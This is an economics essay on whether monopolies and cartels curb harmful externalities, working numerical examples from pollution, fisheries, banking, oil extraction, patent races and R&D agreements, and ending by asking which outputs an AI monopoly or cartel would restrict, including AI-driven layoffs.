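Even with required care, competing firms sell slightly too much, 65 units instead of 62.5, because they pay nothing for the harm that remains. Spulber (1985), in *Effluent Regulation and Long-Run Optimality*, found a similar flaw in giving every firm the same pollution limit, which leads too many firms to enter and the industry to pollute too much. A tax on the pollution itself corrects both care and entry when the firms are small.

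### Why restriction works like a tax on the product

Plott objected to taxing the product instead of the smoke (or, under certain conditions, the input that makes the smoke). The same objection applies to relying on market power.

Spulber explains why a tax on output doesn't affect how a competitive firm trades off one input against another. Let P be the price of the output, f_j the extra output from one more unit of input j, and r_j that input's price. With a tax of τ on each unit of output, the firm buys each input until (P − τ)f_j = r_j. For any two inputs, the ratio of f_i to f_j therefore equals the ratio of their prices, and the tax drops out. A monopolist follows the same rule with marginal revenue, the extra money from selling one more unit, in place of P − τ, and marginal revenue drops out too. Both firms produce less, but neither has a reason to swap a dirty fuel for a clean one.

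The mix of inputs can still change with the scale of production, sometimes for the worse. Spulber notes Plott's finding that a tax on output can raise emissions if polluting is an inferior input, one that a firm uses less of as it grows. Suppose a gas furnace costs a factory 300 dollars and saves 5 dollars of fuel on each unit. The factory installs it to make 80 units but burns coal to make 40. If a unit made with gas does 10 dollars of harm and a unit made with coal does 30, halving output raises total harm from 800 dollars to 1,200.

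Care that takes the form of research has a similar problem. A study that costs 1,000 dollars once and removes 20 dollars of harm from every unit is worth doing if 80 units are produced, because it prevents 1,600 dollars of harm. If only 40 units are produced, it prevents 800 dollars of harm, which is less than the study costs.

### When the harm falls on the industry itself

People sometimes defend concentration by pointing to fisheries, where a single owner takes the harm into account. This mechanism differs from Buchanan's.

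Suppose that boats fish a lake and sell their catch at a price set in a world market. With N boats, each lands fish worth 100 − N dollars a day and costs 20 dollars a day to run. If anyone may fish, boats keep arriving until there are 80, when each only covers its cost and the lake yields no net gain. A sole owner would run 40 boats and earn 1,600 dollars a day. A 41st boat would land fish worth 59 dollars but reduce the catch of each of the other 40 by a dollar, so it would add only 19 dollars, less than it costs to run.

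These numbers match the factory's, but buyers lose nothing here because the world price doesn't change. The fishery's owner also responds to the harm. If each extra boat took two dollars from every other boat's catch, the owner would run 20 boats, while the factory's owner sells 40 units whether each does 10 dollars of harm or 70.

Ownership also affects how much care producers take. Suppose nets that spare young fish cost 5 dollars a boat, and each boat's catch would be worth 10 dollars more if every boat used them. A sole owner with 40 boats buys the nets and gains 200 dollars after paying for them. If 80 boats each had a different owner, one who bought the nets would pay 5 dollars and get back about 12 cents.

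The economist Anthony Scott made the case for sole ownership of fisheries in 1955. His argument depends on the harm from each boat falling on the owner's other boats. If the nets also tore up a seabed that mattered to other people, the owner would ignore that damage, just as the factory ignores the smoke. And if the town could buy fish only from this lake, the owner would keep too many boats ashore to raise the price.

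A government can get the same result without a single owner. A charge of 40 dollars a day on each boat would cut the fleet to 40 and send the 1,600 dollars to the treasury. Charles Goetz and Buchanan questioned in 1971 whether such a tax fully works when firms in an industry raise one another's costs. In their model, each firm notices that its output also raises its own costs a little. Even after the tax, the industry does not produce its output as cheaply as it could, because there are too many firms and each is too small.

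Hay and McGowan (1973), in *External Diseconomies in Competitive Supply*, replied that this was technically correct but almost never important. When an industry has many firms, each firm bears only a tiny part of the harm it causes. If that part were not tiny, the harm to all the others would be so large that the right tax would probably close the industry or leave it too small for many firms to compete in. They added that a fixed charge on each firm, combined with the per-unit tax, would remove any remaining inefficiency.

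So mutual harm among many firms is a reason for a tax or a limit on fishing, and sole ownership is one substitute among several. Courts have been unsympathetic to another substitute, the fishermen's cartel. Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, cite Jonathan Adler's argument that "conservation cartels" could prevent overfishing, though they would raise prices in the short run. American federal courts found several fishermen's associations guilty of restraining trade and held that conserving fish did not exempt them. Dutch shrimp fishermen argued in 2003 that their agreement to land less shrimp promoted methods that did less damage to the seabed. They lost, and in 2011 the competition authority said it welcomed better methods but the fishermen could adopt them without an agreement between rivals.

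### Banks with something to lose

A seller may also take care because a disaster would end its own profits, even if most of the damage falls on others. Some models of AI developers assume this, and economists have debated it in banking for decades.

When a government insures deposits, depositors have little reason to ask what a bank does with their money, and the insurer pays if the bank fails. Suppose a bank can earn 10 million dollars this year by lending safely, or it can gamble, with an even chance of earning 30 million or of failing and losing its licence. If the licence is worth V million dollars in future profit, lending safely is worth 10 + V million and gambling is worth (30 + V)/2 million, so the bank lends safely if V is above 10.

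Michael Keeley made this argument about American banks in 1990. Protection from competition had made their licences valuable. As deregulation let in rivals, the licences lost value, and Keeley argued that banks responded by taking more risk and holding less capital. He found that banks with a high market value relative to their assets, which he took as a sign of market power, held more capital. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that those depositors thought them safer. But a well-run bank may have both a high market value and a low risk of failure, so the pattern alone can't show that market power made the banks safer.

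John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló pointed out in 2005 that borrowers choose much of a bank's risk, and that a bank with market power charges them more interest. Suppose a firm borrows 100 dollars and has two projects. The safe one returns 120 dollars for certain. The risky one returns 130 dollars half the time and nothing otherwise, in which case the firm defaults. If the firm owes 105 dollars, the safe project leaves it 15 dollars and the risky project leaves it 12.50 on average. If it owes 115, the safe project leaves it 5 dollars and the risky project 7.50 on average, so it chooses the risky project.

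A bank that knew about these two projects would stop at 110 dollars. But in Boyd and De Nicoló's model, borrowers' risk rises gradually with the interest rate, so a bank with market power profits from charging a higher rate even though more loans fail. In this model, banks are therefore riskier when there are fewer of them, the opposite of Keeley's conclusion.

Neither side won the dispute. In a model that David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo published in 2010, loans do not all default together, and the higher rates that sound borrowers pay help a bank absorb its losses. As the number of banks rises from one, the risk of bank failure can first fall and then rise.

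Keeley's argument applies to a seller that chooses its own level of risk and would lose its future profits in a disaster. The prospect of losing those profits doesn't deter damage the seller would survive. Trout lists a related problem among the reasons firms take too little care. Some firms are "judgment-proof", meaning their assets wouldn't cover the harm they might be liable for, so they lose no more in the worst outcomes than in any other that uses up their assets. A profitable monopolist has more to lose than a struggling competitor, but if the possible harm is many times its value, it too ignores most of that harm.

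### When buyers will pay for care

Some buyers pay more for electricity from clean sources or for chicken from farms that treat the birds well, which gives firms a commercial reason to take care. Schinkel and Spiegel found that when rivals are allowed to cooperate, the effect on this incentive depends on what they cooperate on.

Their model has two firms with similar but not identical products. Each firm first decides how much to invest in making its product more sustainable, which raises what buyers will pay for it. Then each decides how much to sell. The firms may compete at both steps or coordinate only investment, only output (a production cartel), or both.

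In a version with the factory's numbers, the first buyer of each product would pay 80 dollars above cost. Each unit a firm sells lowers its own price by a dollar and its rival's price by 50 cents. Raising buyers' valuation of a product by v dollars costs the firm v² dollars. The paper's formulas then give these results for each firm, except that the fourth column shows the surplus of all buyers.

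| | Investment (v) | Units per firm | Consumer surplus | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production cartel | 26.7 | 35.6 | 1,896 | 1,185 |
| Competition | 21.7 | 40.7 | 2,482 | 1,184 |
| Coordination of both | 16.0 | 32.0 | 1,536 | 1,280 |
| Coordination of investment only | 15.2 | 38.1 | 2,177 | 1,219 |

A firm that makes its product cleaner wins customers from its rival. When the two set investment jointly, they count the rival's loss against the gain, and both invest less, so the two arrangements that coordinate investment rank last.

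The production cartel comes first because its members no longer compete on output but still compete on quality. They divide sales to maximize joint profit, so the firm with the better product gets a larger share. A firm can therefore increase its share only by investing in quality, and its rival can't take the gain away by expanding output.

In this example the production cartel makes products cleaner than competition does, but it leaves buyers and firms together about 583 dollars worse off. To offset that loss, the cleaner products and smaller output would have to be worth at least as much to outsiders, whom the model leaves out. The best level of investment with these numbers is 40, and all four arrangements invest less than that.

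Buyers can gain from the production cartel if the products are close substitutes and investment is cheap. Suppose that each unit a firm sells lowers its rival's price by 80 cents instead of 50. Investment under the cartel rises to 57, and consumer surplus is 2,612 dollars, against 2,370 under competition. But the firms overshoot the best investment, which is now about 31, and each loses 653 dollars, whereas it would earn 850 under competition. Schinkel and Spiegel note in an appendix that when products are close substitutes and investment is not too costly, firms earn less in a production cartel than under competition, so they would not form one. Their formulas imply that this holds whenever the cartel would benefit buyers.

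The ranking also depends on two other conditions. First, firms must commit to their investment before they set output. When Gareth Myles and Nigar Hashimzade let firms choose price and environmental spending at the same time, a cartel spent less. Second, a firm must keep most of the benefit of its own investment. If buyers hear that "the industry" has cleaned up but don't know which firm did it, each firm can benefit from the other's investment, and the case for joint decisions gets stronger. In the table's example, coordinating investment produces more of it than competition does once a quarter of the benefit spills over to the rival, and more than the production cartel does once about 37 per cent spills over.

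The exception may matter for AI because Trout names considerable spillovers as one reason frontier developers do too little safety research. If he is right, an agreement to do that research together is easier to defend than an agreement on how environmentally clean washing machines should be.

European competition authorities have been willing to consider agreements about sustainability but have refused agreements about output or price, the reverse of what the model supports. They also expect consumers in the market concerned to end up no worse off. Schinkel and Spiegel show that this requirement can push investment below its competitive level. To satisfy it, the production cartel in the table would have to sell as much as competing firms do, 40.7 units each. Investing would then no longer win a firm any sales, so investment would fall to 20.3, compared with 21.7 under competition.

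The requirement also excludes the people Buchanan's result is about. In 2013 Dutch energy companies agreed to close five coal plants with about a tenth of the country's generating capacity. The competition authority objected that prices would rise. It expected other polluters in Europe's permit scheme to buy the unused allowances and emit much of the carbon dioxide instead, which is another form of leakage. The benefit to Dutch consumers was too small to make up for the higher prices, and the authority treated that as decisive even if the world as a whole might gain.

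Schinkel (2023) later urged authorities to stay tough and keep demanding full compensation for consumers. He would ask whether a green agreement would move a stuck industry to a greener state, and whether the agreement would have to continue after that. He thought authorities would do better to pursue cartels that pollute.

### Agreements to take less care

Carmakers on two continents have faced that accusation. In 1969 the United States sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over devices to control exhaust fumes. The government had encouraged the companies to develop such devices together, but according to Time's *Autos*, its lawyers claimed that the companies had used their cooperation to hold the devices back since as early as 1953.

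In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), a federal judge in the Central District of California described the charge as a conspiracy to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing pollution-control equipment, and in buying patents on it. A grand jury had investigated for eighteen months and disbanded without indicting anyone. After eight months of negotiation, the companies accepted a court order without admitting anything. Cities, counties and states that wanted to sue for damages asked the court to let them join the case or to require an admission, and it refused both requests.

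No court established that the companies delayed pollution-control devices, or by how much. Private plaintiffs in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue. The allegation does fit the model, because a company that fitted a good device first would have put pressure on the others to follow, and an agreement that nobody would go first would have saved them all the expense.

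The order barred the companies from agreeing to delay installing a device or to restrain one another's decisions about when to install it, but it let them do lawful research together. A later version, the same court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), kept this distinction. The order also required the companies to license their older shared patents on the devices, without royalties, to anyone who asked.

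The European case had firmer evidence because one of the participants reported it. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. Injecting more fluid removes more of these gases, but the car then needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. According to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated tank sizes and the distance between refills between June 2009 and October 2014, and told one another how much AdBlue they assumed a car would use.

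For the purposes of this case, the cars met the legal standard. Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) reports that the Commission found no sign that the companies had coordinated the illegal software that cheated emissions tests. Their offence was agreeing not to compete to do better than the standard. Reuters' *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen Group $1 bln* (2021) quotes the competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, as saying that the companies had the technology to cut emissions below the legal limit but avoided competing to use it fully. BMW and Volkswagen were fined a total of 875 million euros, and Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* reports that the Commission cut the fines by 20 per cent because it had never before based a cartel decision solely on a restriction of technical development.

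We don't know how much the agreement increased air pollution. The Commission treated the conduct as anticompetitive by its nature, so it did not have to measure the effect. BMW Group claims in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* that it always built tanks well above the agreed sizes and that the Commission acknowledged this.

In e(s)Q, an agreement like this one lowers s without reducing Q, and it may even raise Q because a car with a small tank is cheaper to build. The second-best argument for cartels therefore does not support it.

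The Commission told the same companies that it did not object to some of their joint projects. They could standardize the filler neck so that any bottle of AdBlue would fit any car. They could also write shared specifications for parts, because these set minimum requirements and left each company free to go further. An agreement on a minimum can only raise care, while the agreement on tanks worked as a maximum. In 1999 the Commission had exempted a minimum agreement in which makers of washing machines stopped producing their least efficient models. Buyers saved on electricity and water, and the makers still competed on price and washing performance.

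## Market power and the timing of extraction and innovation

The carmakers' agreement on fluid tanks held back a technology without reducing sales. A monopolist may do the reverse, because selling fewer units does not by itself delay the day when the factory starts making something more dangerous. Whether market power slows an industry down is therefore a separate question from whether it reduces sales today. Economists have studied the first question for resources that run out, where a barrel left unsold now is available later, and for research, where firms compete to be first.

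### The monopolist as the conservationist's friend

Someone who owns a barrel of oil underground can sell it today and put the money in a bank, or wait. If owners expect the price, net of extraction costs, to rise more slowly than money in the bank, they sell now, which pushes today's price down. If they expect it to rise faster, they hold the oil back. Hotelling (1931), in *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources*, concluded that among competing owners the net price rises at the rate of interest. For a monopolist, marginal revenue net of extraction costs rises at that rate.

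Suppose 60 barrels exist, and people can use them now or in a later period. Money in the bank grows by half between the two periods. In each period, demand is P = 100 − Q and a barrel costs $20 to extract, as in the factory example.

| | Sold now | Sold later | Price now | Price later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing owners | 40 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Monopolist | 32 | 28 | 68 | 72 |

Competing owners earn 40 dollars a barrel now or 60 later, and the two amounts have the same value today. If a monopolist sold the same amounts in each period, one more barrel now would add nothing to its profit, while one more later would add 40 dollars. It therefore moves eight barrels to the later period, which raises the price now and lowers it later.

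Hotelling worked out a longer example in which demand grows and deeper deposits cost more to reach. The monopolist takes about 23 years to empty the mine, while the schedule that is best for society, ignoring pollution, takes about 17. He disapproved of the delay and complained that conservationists who wanted outright bans on extraction were helping people who wanted to profit from high prices.

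Robert Solow (1974) made the same point in *La economía de los recursos o los recursos de la economía*, the Spanish edition of a lecture to American economists. He argued that the monopolist is the conservationist's friend if a conservationist is someone who wants resources to last longer than they would under competition.

Solow also gave a reason to welcome the delay even if oil were harmless. Owners may discount the future more heavily than society should, for example because they fear losing their property, and he found it hard to justify discounting the welfare of later generations at all. If society gives later buyers the same weight as present ones, the best plan is to sell 30 barrels in each period, which yields 3,900 dollars of total welfare. The monopolist's plan yields 3,896 dollars and the competing owners' plan 3,800. The monopolist's delay nearly offsets the effect of the owners'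 impatience, much as the factory's markup offsets the smoke.

If society discounts at the same rate as the owners, the monopoly can raise welfare only by postponing harm. Moving the eight barrels costs buyers and owners together about 53 dollars in today's money. If each barrel does d dollars of harm when burned, the move postpones 8d dollars of harm, and postponed harm counts for a third less. The monopoly therefore raises welfare if d is above 20, which is also the factory's threshold. The gain is much smaller than the factory's, though. At 30 dollars of harm per barrel, the delay raises welfare by about 27 dollars, while the factory's monopoly raised it by 400 in a single period.

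Delay is more valuable if someone uses the time to reduce the harm. If a filter that removes all the harm will be ready by the later period, postponing a barrel until then avoids its harm, and the monopoly raises welfare if that harm would otherwise exceed about 7 dollars. If the harm from a barrel grows at the interest rate, postponing it has no benefit.

### When the monopolist is no slower

Stiglitz (1976), in *Monopoly and the Rate of Extraction of Exhaustible Resources*, showed that a monopolist may not delay extraction at all. Suppose that oil costs nothing to extract, and that a 1 per cent rise in price always cuts sales by about 2 per cent. Marginal revenue is then always half the price. Competing owners of 65 barrels might sell 45 now at 20 dollars and 20 later at 30 dollars. A monopolist following the same plan would get 10 dollars from selling one more barrel now and 15 from selling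 one more later. At an interest rate of 50 per cent between the two dates, these are worth the same today, so the monopolist has no reason to change the plan.

Constant elasticity of demand and zero extraction cost both matter. If each barrel costs 4 dollars to extract, competing owners might sell at 20 dollars now and 28 later, because the 16 dollars they earn now would grow to 24 with interest. At those prices, one more barrel now adds 6 dollars to the monopolist's profit, while one more later adds 10, worth about 6.70 today, so the monopolist delays extraction. It also delays if buyers will respond more to price in future, for example because substitutes are coming.

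If buyers will respond less to price in future, a monopolist wants to sell its oil faster than competing owners would. Stiglitz noted that speculators could prevent this if storage was cheap, because the price would rise faster than the rate of interest and they could profit by buying oil and storing it. Speculators cannot stop a monopolist from extracting more slowly than competing owners would, because they cannot sell oil that it is keeping in the ground. Where one large owner shares the market with many small ones, the small ones extract first and the large one waits until they have run out.

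Stiglitz concluded more broadly that a monopolist of an exhaustible resource has little scope to use its power, because it too eventually sells the whole stock. A factory that sells 40 units instead of 80 prevents the smoke from the other 40, whereas an oil monopolist mostly changes when the oil is burned. Much of the damage from carbon dioxide depends on how much oil people burn in total, and for that damage the timing matters less.

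In *Monopoly and the rate of extraction of exhaustible resources*, a note with the same title as the article it answered, Gordon Tullock objected to both parts of the argument. He thought economists assume constant elasticity for mathematical convenience and that the assumption never fits a real situation. He also thought it unrealistic to assume that oil left in the ground now will be used later.

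He could be right about the oil if a substitute arrives. Suppose there are 120 barrels and a cheap clean fuel will make oil worthless after the second period. Competing owners sell 64 barrels in the first period and 56 in the second, which uses up the stock. The monopolist sells 40 in each period, because selling any more would reduce its profit, and 40 barrels stay in the ground for good. Market power then prevents harm as well as postponing it. Benchekroun and colleagues rule this out by assumption in their OPEC model.

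Competition can also empty an oil field too fast for reasons unrelated to price. When several landowners share one pool, each must pump quickly or lose oil to the neighbours. Hotelling described fields crowded with derricks, each costing 50,000 dollars or more, where far fewer would have been enough. The rush also wasted oil and gas because nobody had time to build storage. A sole owner would avoid the rush, as with the fishing lake. An undiscovered invention resembles a shared pool, because the first firm to patent it takes it from everyone else.

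### Patent races

Suppose a discovery is worth 100 million dollars to whichever firm patents it. A laboratory costs 4 million dollars to set up and then succeeds at a rate of 10 per cent a year, however long it has been trying. Firms discount future money at 10 per cent a year. With n laboratories, the average wait for the discovery is 10/n years. The prize has an expected present value of 100n/(n + 1) million dollars, and each laboratory's expected share is 100/(n + 1) million.

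| Laboratories | Average wait | Value of the prize today (millions) | Cost of laboratories (millions) | Net value (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 50 | 4 | 46 |
| 4 | 2.5 years | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 24 | 5 months | 96 | 96 | 0 |

Firms keep entering as long as a laboratory can expect to earn at least its cost, so 24 enter and together spend as much as the discovery is worth. A single owner would set up only four, because a fifth would add just 3.3 million dollars, less than its cost. Each new entrant brings the discovery forward a little, but most of its expected winnings come from reducing the other laboratories' chances of winning.

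Glenn Loury published the best-known version of this model in 1979. In it, firms choose how much to spend at the start, and each firm spends less as the number of rivals grows. In 1980 Tom Lee and Louis Wilde instead assumed that firms pay for research year by year until one succeeds. Each firm then spends at a faster rate when it has more rivals, because it expects to pay for less time. In both models, the discovery comes sooner with more firms, and free entry leads firms to spend too much in total.

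The spending is excessive only if the winner keeps most of what the discovery is worth to society. If the winner could keep just 20 million of the 100 million dollars, four laboratories would enter, which is the best number for society. A single owner with the same 20 million at stake would set up one laboratory, and the discovery would take ten years on average.

Now suppose the winner keeps the full 100 million dollars, but the discovery also does 70 million dollars of harm to outsiders. Society gains only 30 million dollars from it, and the best number of laboratories is two. The single owner's four laboratories yield a net gain of 8 million dollars, while the race's 24 yield a loss of 67 million. The single owner still moves too fast, but is much closer to the best speed than the race is. If the harm exceeds 100 million dollars, the best number of laboratories is zero. The single owner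 still makes the discovery, about two years later than the race would.

These races stay crowded because no laboratory can get ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* contrasts them with models in which research leads to discovery on a predictable schedule. In those models, once one firm has even the slightest lead, its rivals give up because they know they will lose, and the leader can then work at the pace of a monopolist. So you can't tell how fast a race is from the number of firms in it, since ten firms may be no faster than one if nine have no hope of catching up.

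### Firms that already have a product to protect

The firms in the race so far had no existing profits to lose by winning. A monopolist does, as Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962, because the profit from its new product replaces the profit from its old one. Economists call this the replacement effect. Suppose an invention would cut the factory's cost from 20 dollars a unit to 10. The monopolist's profit would rise from 1,600 dollars to 2,025, a gain of 425. If the industry were competitive, a firm that patented the same invention could charge just under 20 dollars, take the whole market of 80 units and earn about 800. If the research cost 600 dollars, the competitive firm would do it, but a monopolist safe from rivals would not.

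Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that the threat of entry reverses the comparison. Suppose an outsider could make the same invention and then compete with the factory on price. The outsider would earn about 800 dollars and the factory's owner would earn nothing. If the owner patented the invention first, it would keep the market and earn 2,025 dollars. Because the owner has more at stake, it will outspend the outsider if the patent goes to whoever spends more. The invention then arrives at least as soon as the outsider would have produced it.

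An incumbent may even pay for inventions it does not intend to use. Suppose the outsider's method costs 30 dollars a unit, more than the factory's own. If the two firms chose quantities as in Cournot's model, the outsider would earn 400 dollars and the factory's profit would fall from 1,600 to 900. The factory's owner would therefore pay up to 700 dollars for a patent on the inferior method, even without using it. Here market power speeds up the research but keeps the result off the market, so whether a monopoly delays a dangerous product can depend on whether "delay" refers to its invention or its sale.

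Economists have challenged the argument mainly on its assumptions:

- Stephen Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that it fails if firms can sell patents. The factory's owner can let the outsider invent and then buy the patent, since the patent is worth far more to a firm that keeps its monopoly. The firm that is better at research wins the race, and a single firm still ends up making the product.
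- Jennifer Reinganum, in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, written soon after Gilbert and Newbery's article, disputed their suggestion that the result would survive uncertainty. When success is partly luck, an incumbent that spends more does not simply take the patent from a rival. It also brings forward the day its existing profits end, and in some cases that makes the outsider the likelier winner.

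*Incumbency and R&D Incentives* (Gans and Stern, 2000) models a market in which a successful outsider licenses its invention to the incumbent, because a monopoly earns more than two competing firms do together. Where patents give weak protection, the incumbent does its own research largely to improve its bargaining position. Both firms then do research, though only one ever sells the product.

Economists disagree about whether competition generally speeds up innovation. Gilbert (2006) still called the subject controversial in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey published more than twenty years after his paper with Newbery.

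### Agreements to coordinate research

Rivals sometimes coordinate their research and go on competing for customers. A pacing agreement among AI developers would be a relative of such a deal. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin, in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988), worked out when it leads to less research. Two firms make the same product and face demand P = a − bQ. Each starts with a unit cost of c. Firm i can lower its own cost by x_i dollars a unit by spending γx_i²/2 on research. A share β of that improvement, between 0 and 1, spills over to its rival for nothing, so firm i's unit cost is

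c − x_i − βx_j

The firms choose their research first and then compete as in Cournot's model. Firm i sells

q_i = [a − c + (2 − β)x_i + (2β − 1)x_j] / 3b

Research by firm j gives firm i some free knowledge but also makes firm j a tougher competitor. These two effects cancel when β is one half. Each firm's research hurts the other if β is smaller and helps it if β is larger.

A firm choosing alone ignores the effect on its rival. It equates the cost of a little more research, γx, with what the research adds to its own profit, 2(2 − β)q/3. Firms that choose together also count the effect on each other, which changes 2 − β to 1 + β. Solving for the research each firm does gives

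- choosing separately: x = (a − c)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]
- choosing together: x = (a − c)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The second is smaller than the first when β is below one half and larger when β is above it. The original article printed an inequality backwards, which obscured the case of small spillovers. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin published a correction in 1990.

The next table uses the factory's demand, its starting cost of 20 dollars, and γ = 4. The last row of each group shows a full cartel, which coordinates both research and sales.

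| Spillover (β) | What the firms coordinate | Research per firm (x) | Unit cost afterwards | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 10.0 | 10.0 | 60.0 |
| 0 | Research only | 4.7 | 15.3 | 56.5 |
| 0 | Research and sales | 5.3 | 14.7 | 42.7 |
| 0.75 | Nothing | 6.3 | 8.9 | 60.7 |
| 0.75 | Research only | 9.4 | 3.6 | 64.3 |
| 0.75 | Research and sales | 10.8 | 1.1 | 49.5 |

As with greener products, an agreement lets rivals stop spending to take each other's sales, so research falls by more than half when none of it spills over to other firms. When three-quarters of it spills over, the agreement raises research by about half.

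Whether the agreement raises total welfare depends on d, the harm in dollars that each unit does to outsiders. With no spillover, the agreement cuts output by 3.5 units and costs buyers and firms together about 100 dollars, so it raises total welfare only if d is above 28. With large spillovers, it adds 3.6 units and about 253 dollars of value, so it raises total welfare unless d is above 71. Sandonís and Mariel (2004), in *Technology and Antitrust Policies in a Polluting Industry*, studied a similar pair of firms that pay an emissions tax and can invest in cleaning up. They found that when production pollutes heavily and environmental policy is loose, cooperative research does not always raise welfare, and allowing the firms to merge may raise it.

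The full cartel with large spillovers does the most research of any arrangement in the table, yet it sells fewer units than any pair of firms that compete for customers. It therefore reduces harm that comes from how many units people use, but increases harm that comes from how advanced the technology is.

### When a research cartel slows a technology

In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, where the products are identical, an agreement slows research only if less than half of each firm's research would have reached the other. In Schinkel and Spiegel's example, where the products differ, the threshold is a quarter. The less closely two firms compete, the less each loses from the other's progress, so less research has to reach the other firm for an agreement to speed up research.

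An agreement to cooperate on research may change how much the firms learn from each other. Partners in a joint laboratory usually share results, which is often the reason for having one. Suppose two rivals whose research did not spill over agree to coordinate it. If they still keep their results to themselves, their unit cost ends at 15.3 dollars instead of the 10 dollars it would have reached without the agreement, and the technology advances more slowly. If the agreement also leads them to share three-quarters of what they learn, the cost falls to 3.6 dollars. Both agreements would be called research cooperation, and IPdigIT (2010), an economics blog, treats spillovers as a key variable in whether cooperation or rivalry produces more innovation.

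Outsiders can undo the delay too. Suppose one group in the patent race controls four laboratories and agrees to build no more, but anyone else may enter. Another 20 laboratories will then enter, because each can expect to cover its cost until there are 24 in total. The discovery still comes after five months on average, as it would with no agreement, so leakage is complete.

Even three outside laboratories that nobody can stop raise the group's most profitable number of laboratories from four to six, since a slow group would now lose the prize. Nine laboratories then run, and the average wait falls from two and a half years to about 13 months. Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* found that free entry has a similar effect on a single incumbent. The replacement effect disappears because holding back would not protect the incumbent's old product for long, as others would make the discovery instead.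 An incumbent that can commit to its research in advance then has more reason to invest than any outsider.

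## Which kind of output an AI monopoly or cartel would restrict

The Buchanan result works for the factory because each unit it sells also pollutes the town, so a higher price reduces both sales and pollution. A company that sells access to an AI model also earns its money from use. But much of the danger people fear from frontier AI depends on other quantities, such as how capable the best model is, and a higher price may leave those unchanged or even increase them.

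The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as harm to the labour market. The table relates these risks to four quantities that market power might restrict.

| Quantity | Harm that grows with it | What market power does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of deployed models | Fraud, unreliable answers, lost jobs | Reduces it, unless customers can switch |
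| Capability of the best model | Help with weapons and cyberattacks, loss of human control | May raise it |
| Speed of improvement | Too little time to test models and prepare for them | Slows it or speeds it up, depending on the rivals |
| Number of independent developers | More chances of a careless release, pressure to cut corners | Reduces it in a merger but not in a cartel |

### Use of deployed models

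Vipra and Korinek (2023) apply Buchanan's point to AI in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. They write that a monopoly's lower output "might be beneficial" if the models cause bias, safety problems or unemployment.

The second-best argument requires the higher price to deter harmful use in particular. A monopolist loses the customers who value its product least, and they may not be the dangerous ones. If fraudsters buy the ten units that buyers value most, at 90 dollars or more each, they still buy all ten at the monopoly price of 60 dollars. The 40 units that the monopoly leaves unsold would have harmed nobody, so it lowers total welfare by 800 dollars, as it would if the product were harmless. One capable user may be enough to build a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, so the total amount of use matters little for those harms.

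Several developers also let anyone download their models for free. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, report that these models consistently match the best models of about six months earlier. Prices for the leading models have fallen too. OpenAI charged 10 dollars per million tokens of input (a token is a piece of text, often a word or less) for its o3 model and 1.25 dollars for GPT-5, its more capable successor. Because customers can switch to the free models, a cartel of the leading developers could raise prices only for tasks that those models cannot do.

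A company that hopes to become a monopolist may start by expanding use. Vipra and Korinek noted in 2023 that several developers offered free access to their chatbots, apparently to win customers before rivals could.

### Layoffs, where use does the harm

Harm does grow with use when employers replace workers with AI, and competition among employers makes it worse. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) starts from the fact that workers are also customers. An employer that replaces a worker keeps all the savings, but the worker then spends less at every firm in the industry, so most of the lost sales fall on rivals.

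In the model, N equal firms each choose what share of tasks to automate. Each automated task saves the firm s and reduces the industry's sales by ℓ. Fitting AI into a firm's work gets harder, at a rate k, as the firm automates more. Each firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k, while the share that maximizes the firms' joint profit is (s − ℓ)/k. The gap, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, grows with the number of firms.

Suppose a task costs $100 when a worker does it and $30 when AI does, so s is 70. A displaced worker recovers $30 of the lost $100 from other work or benefits, and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's goods, so ℓ is 35. The cost of converting a task to AI rises by $1 with each further 1 per cent of tasks converted, so k is 100.

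| Firms in the industry | Lost sales that a firm bears itself, per task | Share of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 35% |
| 7 | 5 | 65% |
| Very many | 0 | 70% |

With very many firms, the industry automates at twice the rate that would maximize its profits. With seven firms, workers and owners are both worse off than at 35 per cent automation, because the extra automation costs the industry more in sales than it saves. Firms automate this much even if they foresee the loss, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do.

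For the same reason, an agreement among only some of the firms causes no leakage, but it achieves only part of the cut. If four of the seven firms coordinate, they bear 20 dollars of the sales lost per automated task and automate 50 per cent of their tasks, while the other three stay at 65 per cent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that even a complete agreement would last, because each member gains by breaking it and rivals cannot easily see how much a firm has automated. They recommend a tax, which would be 30 dollars per automated task with seven firms.

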